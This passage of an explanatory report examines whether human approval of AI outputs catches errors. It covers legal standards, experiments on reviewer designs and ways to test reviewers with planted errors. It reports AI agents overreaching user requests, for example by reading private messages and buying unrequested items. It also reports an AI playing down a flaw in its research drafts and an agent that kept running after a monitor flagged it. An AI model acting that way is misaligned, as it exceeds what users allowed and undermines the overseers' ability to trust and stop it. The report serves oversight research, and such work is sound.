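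A decision that fails the test is no longer generally forbidden. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation can automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

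An employer therefore has less reason to pretend that a person reviews each case. But many employers don't realise that they are automating decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO spoke to about recruitment tools thought the tools merely supported their hiring managers. The evidence suggested that managers concentrated on high-scoring candidates and rarely looked at the rest. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the system marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had been trained to review every score.

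Applicants in that position get neither a real review nor the safeguards for automated decisions. The US campaign group EPIC, commenting on ICO guidance, also warned of a loophole in which a person presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. The ICO's reading closes this loophole in principle, but a rejected applicant cannot easily find out how long anyone looked at the form.

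Regulators sometimes suggest checking how often reviewers agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs. Routine agreement alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless, because even a flawless reviewer will nearly always agree with a good system.

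### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations include rules for automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. These rules don't apply if a business has a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business has to notify people before using the technology, explain the decision on request and, in some cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

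Under a separate California law on health insurance, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Nobody could do all this in the roughly one second per claim recorded in Cigna's internal documents.

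This law is more specific than the European ones because it names the evidence the approver must consider. A regulator can check whether the doctor opened the patient's history, which is easier than judging whether a review was "meaningful".

### Lawyers and engineers

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every filing. By submitting the document, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments are warranted and its factual claims have support, or are likely to have it after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this as their belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This is a form of process accountability, so an honest mistake is no defence if the lawyer made no proper inquiry. Whether an inquiry was reasonable depends partly on how much time the lawyer had.

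In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that the signing lawyer had to apply their own judgement and could not leave this to a trusted colleague. It also held that courts could punish only the individual signer under the rule as it then stood. Under the 1993 version, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, so it has a financial reason to give them time to check.

US state engineering laws go further. An engineer may normally seal a design only if they had "responsible charge" of the work, which broadly means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets this as active involvement from conception to completion, so by its definition, reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

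An engineer who is given a finished bridge design by an AI system might therefore not be entitled to seal it, even after checking every figure. An engineer who set the loads, chose between the options and directed the software's calculations would have a much stronger case. Florida's engineering board also expects engineers in responsible charge to be able to answer detailed questions about the decisions they made. The approvers in most of the AI studies would struggle to answer such questions, because they first saw the work when it was finished.

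The rules also differ in what record they require and whether they apply yet.

| Rule | Record of the approval | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None in the article itself, though other articles require automatic logs | Not yet applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No set form, but the organisation must be able to show that it complied | Applicable since 2018 |
| UK test | How the human was involved, according to the draft guidance | In force since 5 February 2026 |
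| California privacy regulations | No set form in the definition of human involvement | In effect since January 2026, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| California insurance law | The responsible clinician's name and telephone number, in the denial sent to the patient's doctor | In force since January 2025 |
| Rule 11 | The lawyer's signature | In force |
| Responsible charge | The engineer's seal and signature | In force under state licensing laws |

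### Ten seconds a case

Suppose a hiring manager uses AI scores to reject applicants. The manager knows how the scoring works and can overrule any score, but spends only ten seconds on each of 300 applications, or 50 minutes in total. Reading them properly would take five minutes each, or 25 hours.

| Test | Does the review pass? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (once it applies) | Probably, if the software lets the manager understand and overrule the scores | The employer still has to give the manager adequate support, which could include more time |
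| UK test | Probably not, because the manager can't consider the relevant data in ten seconds | The rejections are solely automated, so the employer must provide the safeguards |
| California privacy regulations | Probably not, because the manager hasn't analysed the other relevant information | The employer must follow the rules on notice and explanations, and possibly on opting out |

The results differ because Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows a reviewer to do, while the other two tests depend on what the reviewer does. None of the three sets a minimum review time, and ten seconds could be enough to confirm that an applicant for a driving job has no driving licence.

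A manager who spent the full five minutes would probably pass all three tests, even if they caught none of the scoring errors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. They included 23 proposed or passed laws, along with official guidance and documents about controversial US tools for criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining "meaningful".

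Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that doing so tends to make outcomes worse and can increase racial disparities. The policies also ask staff to spot mistakes made by an algorithm that the government usually adopted because it predicts better than they do.

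Green's second argument is that oversight rules make poor systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether an offender would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it needs to be good enough for that purpose, since the judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

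Oversight rules can also shift blame onto lower-level staff. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system bore more of the responsibility.

He proposes that a public agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a reliable algorithm makes a routine decision, too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless testing shows that the algorithm improves their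 decisions.

The agency would first test human oversight in experiments with ordinary people, then with the staff who would use the system. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval before departments use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm, for example by checking whether they overruled it more often for some racial groups.

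### How strong is Green's case?

One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes several other roles, such as protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and providing someone to hold accountable. A benefits claimant may value a hearing with a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep some human reviewers, but it doesn't justify telling the public that reviewers make the system safe. It also doesn't answer Green's point about blaming staff who had little control.

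His claim about people's abilities is also too broad. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The transcriptionists who edited dictated hospital notes also did well. But these exceptions support his proposal, because an agency would have to test its own reviewers to know whether they do as well.

Green asks for more evidence about algorithms than about the human decisions they would replace. This is a problem if caseworkers already make many mistakes, because a slow approval process could let those mistakes continue for longer. He responds, correctly, that an agency can reform its work in other ways, but that doesn't guarantee it will.

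Tests before launch may also overstate how well reviewers will perform. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A reviewer who does well in a one-day test could do much worse after six months, so Green's later monitoring matters as much as the first experiment.

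*Beyond accuracy* examined 37 current official UK and EU documents and found that they expected testing and oversight but left organisations to choose many of the measures and thresholds. Those choices can greatly affect how many outputs a human reviews. In its experiment, a rule that sent outputs with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of them, depending on how the researcher had set up the same AI model. For 1,200 outputs, that means between about 11 and about 490 reviews.

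### Responsibility for the whole process

Some financial regulators also doubt that checking each output is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider keeping a human in the loop inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want financial firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would for work done without AI. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank their existing controls were under strain.

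Suppose a bank's AI summarises 5,000 customer complaints a day. A clerk who approves summaries can correct the ones they read. A manager responsible for the process can also change the AI model, pay for more reviewers or switch the system off. The manager's wider powers fit the economic argument for putting liability on whoever controls the workload.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists human approval of every decision as one of six forms of oversight in its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It suggests this form for work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. The FSB also says that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and that firms should assess whether their oversight is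 effective. For instance, if people consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations, the firm should investigate possible rubber-stamping.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final report in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) covers the FSB's guidance, which is not binding. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB called for clear, risk-based triggers that require AI agents to seek human approval.

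Following the FSB's practices wouldn't necessarily satisfy data-protection law. The June report lists periodic spot checks as one way to oversee generative AI, but the ICO doesn't count a decision as having meaningful human involvement if nobody reviewed it. A bank can use spot checks to learn how well its system works overall, but they don't help a customer whose loan application nobody read.

### Did naming senior managers change conduct?

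The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for whole areas of a financial firm. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The evidence that this changed conduct is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey didn't measure misconduct. The regime reached different kinds of firm at different times, so researchers could compare firms already covered with those not yet covered, as they did for named audit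 partners in Canada. However, banks and small investment advisers may have been changing in different ways regardless of the regime.

Penalties for individual managers have been rare, but one shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for someone who relies on another party's assurances. In 2018, many TSB customers lost access to their accounts when the bank moved them to a new computer system. In 2023, the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an AI system is accurate, or a department's word that someone reviews every output, could face similar questions.

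## How can an approval step be designed to catch more errors?

Reviewers in experiments caught more errors when they had to give a reason for each decision, and they did better when a warning pointed them to doubtful outputs. When people set rules for an AI agent in advance, more unrequested actions got through. All of these designs have drawbacks. They usually take up the reviewer's time, and they sometimes lead the reviewer to reject good work.

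### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form their own view. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so they can check where the two differ.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of interrupting people. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

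| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but people with no AI still did much better on the pictures where the AI was wrong. Answering before seeing the suggestion had no clear advantage over waiting for it or clicking to see it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

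Overall scores hardly changed, so people who were interrupted probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those pictures, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be chance, but it would matter if real, because most AI tools are wrong less than a quarter of the time. If 60 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same differences would mean about 11 more correct decisions on the wrong outputs and 47 fewer on the right ones.

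A newer trial with doctors found no clear benefit either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who wrote their own assessment first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who answered first scored about nine points lower. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors using it, so the results are weak evidence about catching mistakes.

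The trial revealed a flaw in how the two opinions were combined. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of the cases they sampled, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. When the AI went first, only 3% of its lists included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for an independent second opinion. The flaw is easy to fix by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

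*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Recording the reviewer's first answer also lets the organisation see what happens when people change their minds. In Everett and colleagues' trial, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctor consulted the AI.

Answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case among doctors who followed the instructions. Writing a whole letter before reading the AI's draft would take far longer, so the reviewer could instead note the points that a good letter must contain. However, the approach may not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three designs of this general kind failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

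### Giving a reason for each decision

Writing down a reason is a mild form of process accountability. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested it with 129 university students who had each drafted a short research proposal. An AI suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a theory with references that didn't exist. Half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason.

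Students who had to give reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35% for the other students. They rejected 14% of the sound suggestions, compared with 19% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. So the requirement seems to have made students better at telling good suggestions from bad, rather than just more suspicious.

The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who didn't simply accept every suggestion, the typical time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to about five. That adds about 22 seconds per suggestion, or about six hours per 1,000 suggestions.

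Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with comments like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one with the same reason, "Not really necessary". About 16% of the students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion probably doesn't help much on its own, because the share who accepted everything was similar (32%) in another group that could do so with a single choice. An organisation could ask for something harder to fake, such as the sentence in the source that supports a claim.

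Asking reviewers specific questions may also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Answering only the assumption questions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so asking reviewers which design they prefer isn't a reliable way to choose one.

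A plan may also be a good place to ask for approval, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions.

### Warnings from other AI models

A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial with 72 doctors, who received AI advice on six cases. The advice contained errors in three of them. Giving doctors information about the AI's accuracy and a traffic-light signal derived from three other AI models raised their scores by 7.6 points.

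The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by 14.0 points. A gain of 7.6 points would recover about half of that loss, though separate trials are only roughly comparable. The later trial tested the accuracy information and the traffic light together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

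Warnings based on disagreement between models work best when the models make different mistakes, because a disagreement then marks an output worth checking. Running the extra models costs money, and reviewers spend time on false alarms.

A red light on a correct output wastes time and may lead the reviewer to abandon a good decision. A green light on a wrong output is more dangerous because it looks like independent confirmation. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before any wrong ones appeared, and then followed many of the wrong ones. In the same way, reviewers could come to trust a traffic light that is usually right.

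Suppose an approver catches a third of the 60 wrong outputs when there are no warnings. When a traffic-light system marks each output red or green, they catch 80% of the wrong outputs marked red but only 10% of those marked green, because green reassures them.

| Wrong outputs with a red light | Wrong outputs with a green light | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 41 | 19 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
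| 10 | 50 | 13 | 47 |

In this example, a traffic light that turns red for fewer than a third of the wrong outputs is worse than having no warnings.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. In *Beyond accuracy*, eight versions of a system, all using the same underlying model, assigned topics to questions asked in the UK Parliament. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of these (21%). An approval step that showed a green light whenever the versions agreed would have shown one for all 191. Models from different companies would probably share fewer errors, and some of the human labels may also be wrong.

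### Rules written in advance

People who supervise an AI agent could avoid a stream of approval prompts by setting rules before it starts. They can then decide calmly, with no half-finished task waiting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people from outside the software industry.

Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants reviewed every action and approved or denied each one. Others reviewed only the actions that an AI model passed to them, which included all seven that went too far. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,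 deleting things, and reading private data.

People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 40% for people who wrote rules. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). People who had an AI model screen the actions blocked 54%, but this was not significantly more than the rule-writers blocked after correction for multiple comparisons.

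The rules failed mainly because they settled so little. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the overreach back to them as prompts:

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

When asked about overreach, rule-writers approved it 67% of the time, while people who decided on every action approved it 40% of the time. If the rule-writers had also approved 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same as people without rules. So the rules didn't help because rule-writers chose "ask" so often, and they did harm because rule-writers approved more of the overreach they were asked about.

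The study can't show why rule-writers approved more. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risks, or saw a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. They felt no less in control than the other participants.

"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. The rule for spending money applied to both the lounge pass and an airport ride the user had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have handled both correctly. But 23 of the 35 rule-writers also chose "ask" for private data, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules.

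People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Even among those who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight. The simulation involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment ended, but the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, among participants in the original randomised sample.

Rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time in such a short session once Yan counted the time spent writing them. "Never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

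Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would send back to them and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person. These changes address the reason the design failed, but they need testing. More decisive rules aren't necessarily safer, because a broad "allow" rule, like those many Claude Code users have written, lets almost anything through.

### Fixed points where a person must decide

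A person can also step in at a few fixed points, before the AI builds more work on a bad decision. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, with 280 completed runs of a system that chooses a social science research question, analyses a dataset and drafts a paper.

In half of the 200 main runs, AI did everything. In the other half, prewritten code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so an exciting result couldn't influence them. Three experts, who weren't told which version had produced each output, found critical defects in 72% of the runs without these safeguards and 16% of the runs with them.

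The prewritten code deserves part of the credit. In the other 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues tested the two safeguards separately. These are the shares of runs that failed:

| | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by AI | 45% | 70% |

Each figure covers only 20 runs. Human decisions reduced failures from 52.5% to 32.5% when averaged across both kinds of code, but that difference could still be due to chance. The prewritten code had a larger effect, reducing failures from 57.5% to 27.5%.

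The failure rates also depend on how Zhu and colleagues defined success. They counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed paper, because the error went no further. This is a sensible way to measure whether bad work gets out, but it doesn't measure how many good papers the system produces, so a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero.

In the main runs with both safeguards, 35% of papers fell short on establishing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. If the experts followed the coding rules strictly, people must have withheld at least 19 of the 100 papers. The failure rate among the papers they approved would then be at least 16 in 81, or about 20%. The experts' blinding may also have been imperfect, since only the version with human decisions could end in a refusal.

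One case shows how the safeguards can work together. The AI proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure how a health insurance scheme in rural China affected inflammation. Results from the prewritten code showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. The AI played this down in early drafts, but later AI reviews treated it as a serious defect, and the person refused to approve the paper.

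Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on these decisions, so the cost in human time is unknown.

### Reviewing only some outputs

Selective review sends people the outputs that are uncertain, harmful if wrong or impossible to undo, and leaves the rest to automated checks. Reviewers have more time for each output, and they see errors more often, which should help them stay alert.

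If people review only outputs with low confidence scores, nobody sees the errors with high scores. *Beyond accuracy* recorded how accurate the unreviewed outputs would be if a person saw only those scoring below 0.99. With the default settings, this rule would have sent 36% of the 1,200 outputs to a person. About 55% of those were wrong, judged against the human coders' labels, compared with 30% of all outputs.

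However, about 126 of the roughly 365 errors would have skipped review, so even a perfect reviewer could have caught only about two thirds of them. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering, almost every output scored above 0.99, so only about six of 378 errors would have reached a person. The score in that version may not have reflected confidence in the final answer, but an organisation could easily rely on such a score without noticing the problem.

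Yan found a similar problem when testing an AI model that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that the right rule applies. With a "never" rule in place, the model's errors would have let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its dangerous mistakes. These referrals also increased the share of other tools needlessly stopped or sent for approval, from 4% to 7%.

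Organisations can reduce this risk by also choosing outputs for human review based on how serious the consequences of an error would be. For example, a person can review payments to new recipients and court filings however confident the AI is. People should also check a random sample of the remaining outputs, since otherwise the organisation may never find out about the AI's confident errors.

Someone also has to look for patterns across many outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who monitor the system over time and can have it retrained or redesigned. Reviewers can correct a wrong dose when they see one, and someone who sees the same mistake in 50 prescriptions can get the cause fixed.

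For significant decisions about people, selective review may not satisfy the UK regulator's test of meaningful involvement.

### Supervising without redoing the work

Experts asked to supervise an AI often start by redoing its work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people experienced in grading students' work. Each had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found this inefficient and frustrating and soon realised they couldn't finish.

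Regrading is a good way to form an independent judgement, but it takes about as long as grading without AI, so it makes sense for a few important answers, such as those that decide whether a student passes.

The participants then designed screens to help them supervise. Two of the four groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, because those buttons encouraged them to regrade everything, and kept only a button to finish the whole task. Other ideas included sorting answers by the AI's confidence, grouping borderline cases, and separating the job of finding errors from the job of fixing them. Faas and colleagues did not test whether these designs help people catch more errors. Sorting by confidence would push the AI's confident errors to the bottom of the list.

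Tao and colleagues found that people do better when they justify every decision, but their students had only eight suggestions to consider. With more outputs to review, an organisation could ask for reasons on the few that matter most and let reviewers scan the rest for problems, without an accept button.

### Redesigning a legal drafting pipeline

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft court motions. A lawyer reads each finished draft and either clicks "approve" or writes a memo explaining what is wrong. The firm's drafts contain 1,000 citations a month, of which 60 are faulty. In 40 of these, the AI has invented the case, given the wrong page or altered a quotation. The other 20 are accurate but don't support the argument. The lawyer catches a third of each kind.

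In the redesigned process, the lawyer approves an outline of the arguments before the AI writes anything, because a weak argument is easier to drop at that stage. After the AI writes the draft, software looks up every citation in a legal database and compares the quotations with the originals word for word. The firm can't file the motion until someone has resolved every mismatch.

The lawyer then sees each remaining claim beside the passage that supposedly supports it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Reading a passage beside the claim takes much less effort than repeating the research.

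Two buttons of equal size let the lawyer mark the claim as supported or unsupported. Clicking "unsupported" returns the claim to whoever prepared the draft, so the lawyer can object without writing a correction. For the few cases the motion depends on, the lawyer reads the judgment and writes down what the court decided before seeing the AI's description, then identifies the sentence that supports the argument.

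A lawyer who spends three minutes on each citation and reviews for five hours a day can check 100 citations. The firm sets that as the daily limit and holds any further work or gives it to another lawyer. Checking all 1,000 citations takes 50 hours a month. If the software also wrongly flags 5% of the 940 good citations, resolving those at five minutes each adds about four hours.

Suppose the software finds 38 of the 40 mismatches, and seeing the sources helps lawyers catch half of the citations that don't support the argument. The last column shows what happens if lawyers instead review the draft less carefully because the software has already checked it.

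| | Current process | Redesigned process | Redesigned, but lawyers relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches caught (of 40) | 13 | 38 | 38 |
| Unsupported arguments caught (of 20) | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Faulty citations filed | 40 | 12 | 18 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the firm should automate the database check first. Most of the improvement remains even if the lawyers become less careful. The firm still needs a person to judge whether a real quotation supports the argument, because the software doesn't check that. The Denver appeals court's new rule will also require a human check.

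Finally, the firm replaces the word "approved" with a statement of what the lawyer checked. *Beyond accuracy* proposes that assurance records should also state what nobody tested. A sign-off might read: "I read the cited passage in each of the 34 authorities and corrected one quotation. Nobody has checked the figures in the damages table." A partner who reads this before filing can still have someone check the figures.

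## How can an organisation measure whether approval works?

An organisation can plant known errors in the work and count how many its approvers catch. It can also recheck a sample of approved work, or compare the errors that two independent reviewers find. It can't get the catch rate from the records that an approval system keeps automatically.

### What the logs leave out

Signatures and timestamps record who approved an output and when, but not what the person checked. Review times are slightly more useful, because nobody can read a ten-page contract in eight seconds. But a long review time proves little, since the approver may have left the document open while doing something else.

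The approval rate doesn't show whether approval works either. The 97% rate among Claude Code users could come from careful reviewers of excellent work or from people who approve almost anything. Anthropic had to plant a dangerous command to find out how rarely its testers would stop one.

Errors found after approval are more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether each defect was found during review, after review, or once the work was in use. If approvers caught 40 errors and customers later reported another 10, approvers caught at most 80% of the errors. The true share could be much lower, because customers don't notice or report every error.

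### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners during normal work with a system called threat image projection. It adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the scan again without the fake image, because the bag could also contain a real weapon.

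Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more fakes also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the fakes. The fakes were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons would get through.

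Fakes can be too easy to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In about one in six images, the fake lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to spot. This raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. The choice of bag mattered more, since the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower without the fakes in uncluttered bags.

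Planting fakes may also help people find real targets, because it makes targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, they found 74.4% of the real targets when the researchers planted extra targets and 68.7% when they didn't, with no increase in false alarms. In another, planting only one of the letters did not help students find the other. An airport that planted only fake guns might therefore not get better at finding explosives.

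Chen and Howe (2016) got a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which compared a single reader who saw many planted targets with the usual system of two readers. When volunteers searched for simulated tumours, the planted targets led them to find more of the tumours that counted as real but also to raise more false alarms. The volunteers did not clearly get better at telling tumours from non-tumours.

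### Planting errors in AI drafts

A hospital could test the doctors who approve AI-drafted messages in a similar way. It would take a draft that an expert had checked against the patient's record and change one fact, such as the dose of a medicine. Some doctors would see the altered draft, to measure the catch rate, and others the correct one, to measure false rejections. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) uses matched pairs like this to test an AI system's judgement.

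The planted errors should resemble those the AI makes, so the hospital could take them from past corrections and complaints. Some should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into academic papers. The first attempts were too easy to find, and making better ones also required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

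The hospital should check what happens to the draft as well as whether the doctor objects, because noticing a wrong dose doesn't protect the patient if the doctor sends the message anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, but they rarely revised their own ratings.

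The test must also be safe if the doctor misses the error. The hospital's software could show an altered copy that it can't send, whatever the doctor clicks, just as approving Anthropic's planted command did not run it. Once the doctor decides, the software would reveal the test, restore the original draft and ask the doctor to review it, as airports ask screeners to review the bag. These precautions aren't enough if a doctor might act on a draft before approving it, for example by phoning a patient about an alarming result, so those cases belong in a training simulation.

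Regulators already suggest or require this kind of test. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

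Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested some monitors this way, but nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of human reviewers. Response time also matters, because an agent can keep working until someone stops it. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

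### How many planted errors are enough?

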